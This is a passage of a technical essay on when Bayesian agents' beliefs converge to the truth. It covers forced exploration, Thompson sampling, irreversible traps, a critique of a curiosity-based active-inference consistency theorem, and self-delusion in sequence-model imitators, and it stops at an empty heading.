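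Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the inequality to the posterior probability of the truth in any countable class of theories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior value. If the prior is 0.4 and $\delta = 0.05$, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of staying at or above 0.02 for ever. But it may also stay low for ever. In their example, a misleading first observation counts heavily against the true theory, and the true and false theories make the same predictions from then on. The martingale property keeps the agent from becoming certain of a falsehood that excludes the truth, but the agent still needs evidence that distinguishes the theories to become certain of the true one.

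### When evidence adds up without limit

To see how much evidence is enough, we need a measure of how well an action separates a wrong model from the truth. A convenient one is the *affinity*,

$$\rho_a(\theta)=\sum_y\sqrt{q_{\theta^*}(y\mid a)\,q_\theta(y\mid a)}$$

which is 1 if the two models predict the same for action $a$ and smaller the more they differ. For rates of 0.7 and 0.3 it is about 0.92. After each observation, the square root of the wrong model's odds is on average $\rho_a$ times what it was before. Dividing that square root by the product of the affinities so far therefore gives another nonnegative martingale, and it must converge to a finite number. If the product of the affinities goes to zero, the odds have to go to zero with it. The product goes to zero exactly when

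$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-\rho_{a_t}(\theta)\big)=\infty$$

assuming that no single affinity is zero, in which case one observation would settle the matter. So the odds of a wrong model vanish, with probability one, in every history in which the agent's actions make this sum infinite. If the sum is finite, the odds settle at some positive number instead, provided that neither model rules out an outcome the other allows.

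The posterior reaches the truth in a finite or countable class if this holds for every wrong model. The countable case also needs Doob's argument, because infinitely many small probabilities could otherwise add up to something large. By that argument, the limits of the posterior probabilities are themselves the agent's probabilities given all the data, so they add up to one.

The sum of KL divergences gives the same answer if the likelihood ratios stay between fixed positive limits, as they do with finitely many actions and outcomes when no model rules anything out. Without such limits, the sum can give the wrong answer. Suppose that in period $t$ a rare event has a true probability of $1/t^2$, and the wrong model gives it a probability of $\exp(-t^2)$. The divergence is about 1 per period, so the sum is infinite. But the event occurs only finitely often, so the agent sees only finitely many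 outcomes that are strong evidence against the wrong model.

With finitely many actions, then, every wrong model needs to be separated from the truth by some action that the agent takes infinitely often. With a continuum of actions, even that may not be enough. Choi and Ramamoorthi give the example of estimating a slope $\beta$ from observations $y_i=\beta x_i+\text{noise}$, where the $x_i$ shrink so fast that the sum of their squares is finite. If $x_i=1/i$ and the noise has variance 1, the sum of squares is 1.64, and infinitely many observations still leave a standard error of 0.78.

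The same thing can happen to the seller whose two demand curves cross at a price of 1. A price that differs from 1 by a small amount $h$ yields an average log-odds gain of about $0.72h^2$. If the seller sets a price $0.1/t$ away from 1 in each period $t$, the average gain over all periods totals only 0.012. With deviations of $0.1/t^{1/4}$, the total grows without bound, reaching about 1.4 by period 10,000.

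Du and colleagues study a continuum of hypotheses in which outcomes are a linear function of the action's features plus normal noise. Their general theorem requires the information about the least explored combination of features to grow without limit, and faster than the logarithm of the information about the most explored one. The posterior then concentrates around the best-fitting estimate, and the prior's influence disappears. For bandits with separate options, trying each option infinitely often is enough.

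The prior's influence may fade very slowly, because the number of times the best bandit algorithms try inferior options grows only about logarithmically with the number of periods. The agent's error bars can also be wrong. Du and colleagues show that when Thompson sampling assigns two equally good options in batches, the usual 95% interval can contain the true value less than 95% of the time, however much data there is.

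None of this is a concern when informative data arrive regardless of what the agent does. Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, study a shop that orders stock while learning about demand, which it observes in full and can't influence. Their posterior converges to the truth however the shop orders. If the shop saw only its sales, and not the customers it turned away, its orders would limit what it could learn.

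### Schedules of forced trials

The simplest way to keep evidence accumulating is to force the agent to try B in certain periods, whatever it believes. If B's true rate is 0.7, each trial adds an average of 0.34 *nats* (the unit of log-odds with natural logarithms) to the log-odds of the truth against the 0.3 model. The table compares four schedules.

| Periods in which the agent must try B | Trials by period 10,000 | Average nats by period 10,000 | Average nats by period 1,000,000 | Grows without limit |
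|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 100 | 34 | 339 | yes |
| 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 13 | 4.4 | 6.4 | yes |
| Period $t$ with probability $1/t$ | 9.8 on average | 3.3 | 4.9 | yes |
| Period $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ | 1.6 on average | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |

Forced trials at the square-numbered periods leave almost no doubt by period 10,000. Trials at powers of two also lead to the truth eventually, but there are only 13 by then, and an agent that started from even odds with no other evidence would still have a 6% chance of favouring the wrong rate. If a trial is forced in period $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, the trials eventually stop. Half of all agents on this schedule never make another forced trial after the first period, and by period 100 the chance of another is only 1%.

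Forced trials cost little in total if B is bad. At 20 cents each, the 100 trials on the square-numbered schedule cost $20 over 10,000 periods, and the average cost per period goes to zero. But each trial still costs 20 cents, however late it comes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use the powers-of-two schedule to make this point in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. An agent that follows it loses very little in total, but at each trial it does something it has long known to be a mistake.

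### Thompson sampling

An agent that uses Thompson sampling experiments less as it learns more. It acts on a model drawn from its posterior, so the probability that it tries B equals its current belief that B's rate is 0.7. A run of failures makes further trials less likely, but if the rate really is 0.7, that belief does not shrink to zero, by Ville's inequality. For an agent with a prior of 0.4, there is at least a 95% chance that the probability of trying B never drops below 2%. The agent therefore tries B infinitely often, and its posterior converges to the truth.

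If B's true rate is 0.3, the posterior also converges to the truth, but more slowly. The agent tries B less and less often, roughly twenty times in the first 10,000 periods, and its remaining belief in the 0.7 rate shrinks only about as fast as $1/t$. *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (2023) proves that the error can shrink exponentially even if some actions reveal nothing. Its assumptions ensure that the agent returns to an informative situation in a roughly constant share of periods, which an agent that has rightly settled on A doesn't do.

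Leike and colleagues proved a much more general result. Their agent considers a countable class of environments that includes the true one. The environments may have hidden states, depend on the entire past and never return to an earlier situation. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover nearly all the discounted value, and then draws again. Over time, the expected difference between the future value of the agent's behavior and that of the best policy for the true environment goes to zero.

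The proof starts with the facts established above: the posterior probabilities converge, and the true environment's probability doesn't vanish. The agent also becomes good at predicting the results of its own behaviour. That behaviour is random, because each environment that keeps a positive posterior probability has some chance of being drawn next. To predict its own results well, the agent must therefore predict what would happen under the best policy for any of these environments. So the surviving environments must nearly agree with the true one about those policies, and a policy that is best for one of them is nearly best in reality.

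AIXI lacks this protection, so the dogmatic prior can keep it from ever deviating. If a Thompson sampling agent with the same prior is 99% sure that deviating is fatal, it still samples some other environment about once in every hundred draws and can then find out whether its belief is correct.

The agent in this theorem learns to act well without necessarily learning the truth. Leike and colleagues note that its posterior generally concentrates on a set of environments that the agent can't tell apart from the true one. If an action isn't optimal in any of these environments, the agent may never try it and may be wrong about it forever. Some methods that add a bonus for information to the payoff do explore such actions.

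The agent may also keep making mistakes forever. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that can choose between a safe option and a detour that only loses reward. For every future date, one of its models predicts that the detour will become worthwhile after that date. Each attempt refutes the models whose dates have passed, but models with later dates always remain. The agent therefore takes the detour infinitely often, although the probability that it does so at any given time goes to zero.

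Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward while it learns. Suppose option 1 yields 0.995 every period, and exactly one of 100 other options yields 1 while the rest yield nothing. Under every model one of the other options is best, so Thompson sampling never chooses option 1. It tries the others one after another, earns nothing for about 50 periods, and then takes 10,000 periods to make up the loss at 0.005 per period. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that maximised its expected payoff would stay with option 1.

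### Actions that can't be undone

So far, a bad trial has cost the agent a little money and left it free to try again. Continued experimentation becomes dangerous if a trial can ruin the agent permanently. Suppose each trial of B carries an independent 1% risk of ending all future payoffs. An agent that tries B at the square-numbered periods has a 37% chance of surviving to period 10,000. With trials at powers of two, its chance is 88%, but it has gained only 4.4 nats. Any schedule with infinitely many trials eventually ruins the agent with probability one, and this happens before the posterior reaches certainty, which it can do only in the limit.

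If the danger is instead a fixed property of the action, so that B is either always fatal or always safe, a single trial shows which. The agent then has to decide whether to risk that trial. Thompson sampling doesn't account for this risk. If it draws a model in which B is safe and better, it takes B, even if 99% of the posterior probability is on models in which B is fatal.

The guarantee Leike and colleagues proved doesn't protect the agent from traps, because it compares the agent's policy with the best one available from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap, all actions are equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues add that to meet this standard in every environment, an agent has to explore the traps too, since any of them might contain "hidden treasure".

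One way to bound the agent's losses from the beginning is to assume that the environment is *recoverable*, meaning that even after the worst possible start, an agent that switches to the best policy regains nearly all of the value it would have had, with a shortfall that shrinks to zero over time. If the agent's horizon also grows, but not too quickly, its average loss per period compared with the best policy for an agent that knows the environment goes to zero. With a constant discount factor, the horizon doesn't grow, so the environment would be recoverable only if the agent could recover faster and faster. Without recoverability, no agent can guarantee that its average loss goes to zero, because an action that is the only way to a high payoff in one environment may be a trap in another that has looked the same until then.

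An agent can try to avoid traps by using its posterior to veto actions. Bengio and colleagues keep a set of plausible models and reject any action to which at least one of them assigns too high a probability of harm. A model stays in the set if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior probability of itself and all models ranked above it. By Ville's inequality, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times its prior probability.

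One experiment tested the method on a bandit with ten options that "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. In 10,000 episodes of up to 25 periods each, agents with $\alpha$ close to zero rarely died but rejected almost every action and earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the veto rarely applied and agents often died. Agents with values in between did about as well as those that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior.

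An agent that rejects an action gives up the evidence that could have shown the action to be safe, so it may never learn that it was too cautious. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the agent evidence about actions before it tries them.

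## A consistency theorem for agents that value information

An agent can also keep experimenting because it counts information as part of its payoff, so it takes a worse action if it expects to learn enough from doing so. In February 2026, Li and colleagues, whose definition of "self-consistent learning" appeared earlier, published a theorem that such an agent's posterior converges to the truth if the agent values information highly enough. The idea behind the proof is simple and useful, but the theorem needs repairs, and its conditions are more restrictive than they look.

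### Active inference

*Active inference* is a theory of behaviour from computational neuroscience, associated mainly with Karl Friston. An active inference agent chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*. This quantity is low when the agent expects outcomes that it prefers and that will change its beliefs a lot (Wei, 2024, *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*).

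The agent's preferences take the form of a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, a companion paper by the same team, turn this into an ordinary trade-off. They give an outcome $y$ with cost $h(y)\ge 0$ a preferred probability proportional to $e^{-h(y)/\beta}$. Minimising expected free energy then means choosing the action $a$ that maximises

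$$\beta\,I_t(a)-E_t[h(y)\mid a]$$

The second term is the cost the agent expects under its current posterior. The first term contains the expected information gain $I_t(a)$, the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. Entropy, $-\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\ln\mu(\theta)$, measures uncertainty. It is zero for an agent that is certain and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for one that considers four models equally likely. The *curiosity weight* $\beta$ is the most cost the agent will accept for one nat of expected information gain.

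The earlier agent chooses between a fair coin and coin B, with a prior of 0.4 that B's success rate is 0.7 rather than 0.3. If each failure costs the agent a dollar, the fair coin has an expected cost of 50 cents and provides no information. B has an expected cost of 54 cents and an expected information gain of 0.079 nats. The agent therefore picks B only if its curiosity weight is above 0.51.

Wei studied agents that know how their environment works but can't see its current state. Adding the information term narrows the gap between an agent that plans as if it will never learn anything and one that plans optimally, but it can also distract the agent from its task. Wei described this result as the first bound on the losses of active inference agents. Li and colleagues' claim to the "first theoretical guarantee" can therefore hold only for agents that have to learn how their environment works.

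### The theorem

Theorem 5.1 in *Curiosity is Knowledge* applies to a discrete model class that contains the truth $\theta^*$. The first of its three conditions is that the prior has finite entropy $H_0$, which always holds if there are finitely many models.

The second is *distinguishability*. Let $\Delta_\theta(a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ according to model $\theta$ minus its true expected cost. On average over the wrong models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, this difference must be at least some $A>0$ for the action the agent takes:

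$$\frac{\sum_{\theta\neq\theta^*}\mu_t(\theta)\,\Delta_\theta(a_t)}{\sum_{\theta\neq\theta^*}\mu_t(\theta)}\;\ge\;A$$

The third is *sufficient curiosity*, which sets a minimum for the curiosity weight in each period:

$$\beta_t\;\ge\;\min_a\frac{E_t[h(y)\mid a]}{I_t(a)}$$

Let $w_t$ be the total posterior probability of the wrong models at the start of period $t$, and let $\beta$ be the largest curiosity weight the agent uses. The theorem states that the expected value of $w_T$ is at most $\varepsilon$ if

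$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\beta H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

With four equally likely models, $\beta=2$, $A=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is 555 periods. It is proportional to $\beta$, so it is tightest when $\beta$ is just large enough for the theorem to apply.

### The proof

If the curiosity weight is high enough, at least one action offers information worth as much as the action's expected cost. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so the same is true of that action:

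$$E_t[h(y)\mid a_t]\le\beta\,I_t(a_t)$$

By the distinguishability condition, the agent overestimates the cost of its action by at least $A\,w_t$. The true expected cost can't be negative, so the agent's estimate of the cost is at least as large as the overestimate. Together, these give

$$A\,w_t\le\beta\,I_t(a_t)$$

As long as the agent gives wrong models substantial probability, it must therefore expect to learn something from its next action. But it starts with only $H_0$ nats of uncertainty, so its expected gains over all periods can't add up to more than that. Summing over $T$ periods gives

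$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}E[w_t]\le\frac{\beta H_0}{A\,T}$$

The agent starts with a fixed amount of uncertainty, and every period in which it is badly wrong uses up some of it. This is a different way to reach the truth from the accumulation condition in the previous section, and it gives an explicit number of periods.

### Which expectation the proof uses

The last inequality limits the average error over $T$ periods, whereas the theorem is about the error in period $T$. The average error over 555 periods can be 0.05 even if the error is 0.5 in each of the last 55. The appendix concludes only that the error is small in at least one period.

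The expectation is a bigger problem. Expected gains add up to at most $H_0$ under the agent's own predictions. Under those predictions, as in Doob's theorem, the agent's beliefs stay the same on average. If the true model is one of four equally likely ones, the expected value of $w_t$ is 0.75 in every period, so it can't fall to 0.05. The theorem makes sense only if the expectation is taken under the true process.

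Under the true process, the bound on the agent's expected total gain is multiplied by one over the prior probability of the truth. The agent's predictions are an average of its models' predictions, weighted by the prior, so if the truth has a prior probability of one quarter, the agent gives every possible history at least a quarter of its true probability. Its expected total gain under the true process is then at most $4H_0$, and the required number of periods rises from 555 to 2,219. If the truth had a prior probability of one in a thousand, the factor would be a thousand.

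Using the true process also solves the problem with the average, because Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, show that observations then never lower the expected posterior probability of the truth. The expected error in period $T$ is therefore no larger than the average up to then.

The conditions still can't hold with the same constants on every history the agent considers possible. If they did, the agent would expect the sum of $A\,w_t$ to be $0.1\times0.75\times T$, which cannot exceed $\beta H_0=2.77$. That limits $T to at most 36, far short of 555. The conflict comes from histories on which a wrong model happens to look right. On these, the agent becomes nearly sure of that model and expects to learn almost nothing, although $w_t$ is close to one. The conditions can at best hold on most of the histories that the true process produces, and the probability of the rest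 has to be added to the bound on the error.

### Differences in cost and differences in evidence

The distinguishability condition requires wrong models to predict a higher cost, not just different outcomes. An agent that cares only about learning assigns zero cost to every outcome, so $A$ is zero and the bound on $T$ is infinite.

Yet this agent does learn the truth in the simplest case of learning through curiosity, which the theorem does not cover. In this case, the agent has finitely many models and actions, and each pair of models can be separated by some action. The agent always takes the most informative action, and its total expected information gain is limited, so eventually it expects almost no information from any action. This can happen only if the agent is nearly certain of one model, which must be the true one because the true model's probability does not shrink to zero.

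The sign of the difference also matters. If B's true rate is 0.7, the wrong model predicts 40 cents too much cost per toss, and the condition holds with $A=0.4$ whenever the agent tosses B. If the true rate is 0.3, the wrong model predicts 40 cents too little, and the condition fails. The condition requires the agent's wrong models to be pessimistic on average about whatever it is doing. Learning doesn't require this pessimism, since a toss of B is equally informative in both cases.

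### How much curiosity is enough

A fixed curiosity weight does not guarantee that the agent learns the truth. The table shows what happens to the agent with a prior of 0.4 if B's true rate is 0.7.

| Curiosity weight | When the agent quits B | Chance that it ends up on the fair coin for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | never starts | 100% |
| 1 | 1 more failure than successes | 43% |
| 2 | 2 more | 18% |
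| 10 | 3 more | 8% |
| 50 | 5 more | 1% |

A higher weight, like greater patience, makes the agent give up later, but the agent can still give up at any weight, because the information gain shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes sure that B is bad.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, proved a similar result for agents that face a sequence of decisions in each round. For any fixed weight on information, they construct a problem with four states and two actions in which the agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently giving up the best action. After $N$ tries of an action, the expected information from another try falls as $1/N$, but the error in the agent's estimate of the action's value falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, so the information bonus becomes too small to make up for an unlucky estimate. To keep total losses over $K$ rounds in proportion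 to $\sqrt K$, the weight has to grow at least about as fast as $\sqrt K$, unless the prior is extremely optimistic. They found that the weight needs to grow only very slowly if the bonus is the square root of the information gain.

The sufficient-curiosity condition doesn't use a fixed weight, but it is too strict. It requires the information from some action to be worth that action's entire expected cost, although the information only needs to outweigh the *extra* cost compared with the agent's other options. The agent with a prior of 0.4 tosses B at any weight above 0.51, but the condition requires 6.8. Charging the agent an additional dollar per period, whatever it does, would leave its choices unchanged but raise the required weight to 19.

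The required weight also grows as the agent learns, because less information is left to gain. If B's rate is 0.7, the required weight is 11 when the agent is 90% sure of this rate, 91 when it is 99% sure and 887 when it is 99.9% sure. At these beliefs, the agent would toss B even if it had no curiosity.

The agent learns nothing from the fair coin, and tossing it has an expected cost, so its score is negative. The condition guarantees that B's score is at least zero, so an agent that meets it never tosses the fair coin. If B is bad, the agent becomes certain that B is the worse coin but keeps tossing it forever, at a loss of 20 cents per period.

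Even when all three conditions hold, the bound may never become small. Suppose every action has an expected cost of at least $c$. The agent must then value its expected information at $c$ or more in every period, which over $T$ periods requires $\beta H_0\ge cT$. The bound on the average error, $\beta H_0/(AT)$, therefore can't fall below $c/A$. If B is good, $c$ is 0.3, because even a good coin fails 30% of the time, and $A$ is 0.4. The theorem therefore can't guarantee an average error below 75%, although an agent that keeps tossing B quickly learns its rate. A useful guarantee requires actions with an expected cost close to zero.

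### The regret theorem

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on *regret*, the total loss compared with always taking the best action, under the same curiosity condition. The agent searches for the best point of an unknown smooth function, which it models as a Gaussian process, a standard way of assigning probabilities to functions. The bound has one term for the curiosity weight times the most information $T$ observations can provide, one for the agent's uncertainty about the function, and one for errors in its estimate of how undesirable outcomes are.

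Li and colleagues call the result "no-regret", which normally means that the average loss per period goes to zero. Their bound cannot establish this when outcomes are noisy. In their one-dimensional test problem, the cost is the distance between the observed value and the best possible one, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the expected cost is at least 0.04 even at the best point. By the argument just used for $c$, the first term of the bound grows by at least 0.04 per period, although the agent's true loss at that point is zero.

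### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the consistency theorem in a simulation with six possible states of the world and four actions. One action distinguished the states clearly, with an average gap of about 1.5 between their readings and noise of 0.2. The other three barely distinguished them, with gaps of about 0.05. The cost was proportional to the square of the reading. They varied one factor at a time and measured the probability the agent still assigned to the wrong states, averaged over five runs.

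They tried prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 on the truth, and the agent learned faster when this probability was higher. It also learned faster when differences in expected cost were larger, but learning stalled when those differences were negative on average. After comparing curiosity weights of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.05, they concluded that sufficient curiosity is necessary for consistent learning. The theorem shows only that it is sufficient, and the coin example shows that an agent may need far less curiosity.

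The weight of 2.0 doesn't meet the condition throughout either. Noise alone gives every action an expected cost of at least 0.006, so the condition requires some action to offer at least 0.003 nats of information. Once the agent is about 99.97% sure of the state, its remaining uncertainty is less than that, and the theorem doesn't cover any further convergence. In the comparison of priors, entropy and the prior weight on the truth changed together, so their effects can't be separated. With five runs, the differences would need to be large to be convincing, and the error bars show only a fifth of a standard deviation, which is less than half the standard error. The simulation supports the general direction of each effect but doesn't test the formula for $T$.

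In a second set of simulations, closer to a practical task, an agent chooses where to measure a chemical plume to find its source among 400 locations, the wind among 400 possibilities, or which of six sources are active. It incurs a cost whenever a reading exceeds the sensor's limit. The agent needed a higher curiosity weight when readings carried less information about the unknown quantity, which fits the curiosity condition, where cost is divided by information. Too high a weight made the estimates worse. The distinguishability condition fits this task badly because, close to the true source, readings are more likely to exceed the limit than most wrong candidates predict, which gives the cost difference the wrong sign.

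The third experiment measured the regret of an agent placing energy resources in a simulated five-node power grid. The agent had to learn how to weigh voltage fairness, cost, service to priority areas and resilience. When it used a fixed cost estimate that gave one of these factors five times its proper weight, its regret kept growing roughly in proportion to time. When it used learned preferences, its regret levelled off once the preferences had converged.

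After the consistency theorem, Li and colleagues suggest raising the weight in practice when information is scarce, but after the regret theorem they suggest lowering it over time. The schedule in *Pragmatic Curiosity* raises the weight when information is scarce relative to cost, lowers it as the agent's uncertainty shrinks, and keeps it below a maximum.

In three monitoring tasks with 20 runs each, the best fixed weights were 0.1, 0 and 5, so no single value suited all three. Even with a weight of zero, the agent had some reason to learn, because the payoff in these tasks included the expected improvement in a later decision. Across the settings tested, the schedule came within 5% of the best result 44% of the time, compared with 20% for fixed weights, which is a good reason to use it. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because the schedule lowers the weight late in learning, when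 the curiosity condition typically requires a higher one.

### When the truth is outside the model class

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may be conservative and can degrade under misspecification. The plume simulations avoided misspecification because the true source, wind and combination of active sources were always among the candidates. The proof also requires the true model to be among the candidates, since $w_t$ measures the probability of every model except the true one.

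Raising the curiosity weight does not solve the problem. The agent that is certain the red and blue coins have the same success rate expects to learn as much from tossing one as the other, so curiosity gives it no reason to compare them at any weight.

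## Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent's record contains both its actions and their outcomes, but only the outcomes are evidence about the world, so the updates in earlier sections never used the probability of the agent's own action. An agent that does use this probability can become sure of something it has no evidence for, even if its hypotheses include the true state of the world and it tries every action often.

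### Why the choice drops out of the update

Suppose the agent has seen the history $h_t$ and takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$. If we count both the action and the outcome as data, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_{t+1}(\theta)=\frac{\mu_t(\theta)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,q_\theta(y_t\mid a_t)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu_t(\theta')\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,q_{\theta'}(y_t\mid a_t)}$$

$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the same under every model, so it cancels, as it did in the earlier formula for the odds, and leaves only the probability of the outcome given the action.

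The factor doesn't cancel when someone watches a better-informed person act. If a neighbour who has read the weather forecast leaves with an umbrella, an onlooker should think rain more likely, but someone who takes an umbrella on a whim shouldn't treat that choice as evidence of rain.

The cancellation also requires the agent to remember what it based its choice on. A doctor who finds an old prescription she wrote, but has forgotten the examination, can rightly treat the prescription as evidence about the patient.

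Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, illustrate the rule with a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses it to simulate a new data point. She would never update her model on that point, because it only reflects what the model already assumed. But suppose the source of the data then produces a real point that depends on the simulated one. She should update on the real point, taking the simulated value into account, but her update should still leave out the probability of simulating that value.

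### A guess that looks like knowledge

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* how sequence models can break this rule. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with text. Suppose its training data record what experts did and what happened next, but not what the experts knew. In these records an action is evidence of what the expert knew, and the model learns to use it that way. A designer can turn the model into an agent by having it take the actions it predicts an expert would take. The model then uses its own actions as evidence, as if an expert had chosen them.

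In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert always opens the right box. The model has no information about which box that is, so it picks one at random. It then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in the box it picked, although the true probability is one half. They call this self-delusion.

An expert who makes mistakes can cause the same error. Suppose one of two coins, left or right, has a success rate of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The expert knows which is better and tosses it 90% of the time. An imitator that has learned from the expert's records, but doesn't know which coin is better, picks left at random. If it treats this choice as the expert's, its probability that left is better becomes

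$$P(\text{left}\mid a=\text{left})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

The correct update uses a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Writing $do(a)$ means that something other than the usual causes set the action to $a$. Here the usual cause is the expert's knowledge, which had no part in the imitator's choice, so

$$P(\text{left}\mid do(a=\text{left}))=P(\text{left})=0.5$$

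Once the imitator has also seen the outcome $y$, the two updates are

$$P(\theta\mid a,y)\propto P(\theta)\,\pi_E(a\mid\theta)\,q_\theta(y\mid a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),y)\propto P(\theta)\,q_\theta(y\mid a)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's rule for choosing. The table shows both for an imitator that picks left three times and fails each time.

| | Belief that left is better, if choices count as evidence | Belief if choices are interventions |
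|---|---|---|
| Before the first choice | 50% | 50% |
| After choosing left | 90% | 50% |
| After the first failure | 79% | 30% |
| After choosing left again and failing | 94% | 16% |
| After a third choice and failure | 98% | 7% |

Three failures in a row leave the first imitator almost certain that it has the better coin, because each choice of left multiplies the odds by 9 and each failure divides them by only 7/3.

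Under this notation, actions can still change beliefs about the state of the world. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize went, choosing a box would tell the agent where the prize is. To apply the rule, the agent needs to know what causes what, which it can't learn from the frequencies in the expert's records.

### When the choices outweigh the outcomes

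The imitator's error is a form of misspecification. The imitator's model class contains a world where left is better and another where right is better, but an expert acts in both, so the class leaves out the possibility that the person acting is ignorant.

Suppose the right coin is better but the imitator has become nearly certain that the left one is. It then picks left 90% of the time, as an expert would if left were better. On average, its choices add 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, per period to the log-odds in favour of left, while the outcomes subtract only 0.34. The false hypothesis therefore fits the whole record of actions and outcomes better than the true one does.

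Ville's inequality no longer limits how far the odds can move against the truth, because it requires each observation to multiply a wrong model's odds by 1 on average. If the agent makes its first choice at random and counts it as the expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by 9 half the time and by 1/9 the other half, an average of 4.6.

If the expert is right only a fraction $p$ of the time, the choices add $(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ nats per period instead. This equals the 0.34 nats from the outcomes when $p$ is 0.7. Better demonstrations therefore make this error worse, because an imitator can recover from a wrong belief when $p$ is below 0.7 but can get stuck when it is higher.

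Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found abrupt changes of this kind in simulations with five options, one of them correct. They varied how often the expert erred and how noisy the feedback was. A small change in either could turn an imitator that eventually matched the expert into one that repeated its first random choice for 2,000 rounds, which was correct only one time in five. The imitator was more likely to succeed when the expert made more mistakes. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions succeeded whenever the feedback carried any information.

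Ortega and colleagues show a few runs of a similar problem, in which the best of five options pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. In three runs, the imitator counted its own choices as evidence. One of these imitators picked the same inferior option in 19 of 20 rounds, although it was paid only five times. Another settled on an inferior option, and the third found the best one. In all three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it moved towards the best option.

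The error also appears in more complicated tasks. Swamy and colleagues trained imitators to control two simulated robots whose target speed only the expert knew from the start. A record of the last five steps should have helped an imitator work out the target, but imitators trained only on demonstrations did worse with the record than without it. Developers of self-driving cars had reported similar behaviour, with steering or braking systems that repeated their last action.

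*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this could be dangerous. Human drivers slow down when they have heard a forecast of ice, even if they can't see any on the road. A car trained on their driving without access to the forecast could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

An imitator doesn't have this problem if the observations reveal what the expert knew, because the expert's choices then add no information and both updates give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

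### Training remedies and what they require

If designers can write down how the hidden state affects outcomes, they can solve the problem by leaving the action's probability out of the update. Under Ortega and Braun's "Bayesian control rule", the agent updates only on outcomes, draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as the expert for that hypothesis would. This is a form of Thompson sampling. It may not converge to the right behaviour if the agent's actions don't produce outcomes that distinguish the hypotheses.

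A neural network that has learned to predict whole records has no such factor to remove, so the correction has to come from training. Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden state would do, then takes its own action, and the world responds. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the model is penalised more heavily the less probability it gave to that choice. Because the actions in the model's record are now its own guesses, it learns that they carry no information about the hidden state.

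This requires an expert who knows the hidden state and is available throughout training. A fixed set of demonstrations isn't enough, because once the model picks a different action from the one in the demonstration, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, since the hidden state may have been different there, and adding more recordings doesn't solve this. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues left the case without an available expert as an open problem.

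In Vuorio and colleagues' method, the imitator learns to infer the hidden state from its own experience instead of from the expert. It first acts in the real environment and learns what the environment's responses reveal about the hidden state. It then infers the hidden state behind each of the expert's demonstrations and learns what the expert does in each state. The method assumes that the hidden state stays fixed during each episode and that the imitator can explore safely.

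They also prove that demonstrations alone can suffice under much stronger assumptions. The imitator needs infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long, and every combination of situation and action must keep recurring in each one. Each demonstration then fully shows how the world behaves in one hidden state and what the expert does there. The imitator can compare the outcomes of its own actions with those in the demonstrations and copy the expert from the ones that match.

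Another remedy is to train the model further on its own attempts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of five switches changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. A small model trained on the experts' games had never seen a failed attempt, so it predicted that its own guesses would open the lock. Further training on its own games, with failures marked, cut the divergence between its predictions and the actual results from 1.39 to 0.18, though it opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time compared with 16%). This remedy needs no expert, but it does need a signal of whether each attempt succeeded.

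Designers who control how the demonstrations are made can also mix in random actions, as *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) proposes. If the expert in the two-coin example had to choose at random half the time, they would pick the better coin 70% of the time instead of 90%, and the imitator's first guess would move its belief to 70%. The error gets smaller but disappears only if every action is random, and then the records no longer show what the expert would do.

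### Evidence from current language models

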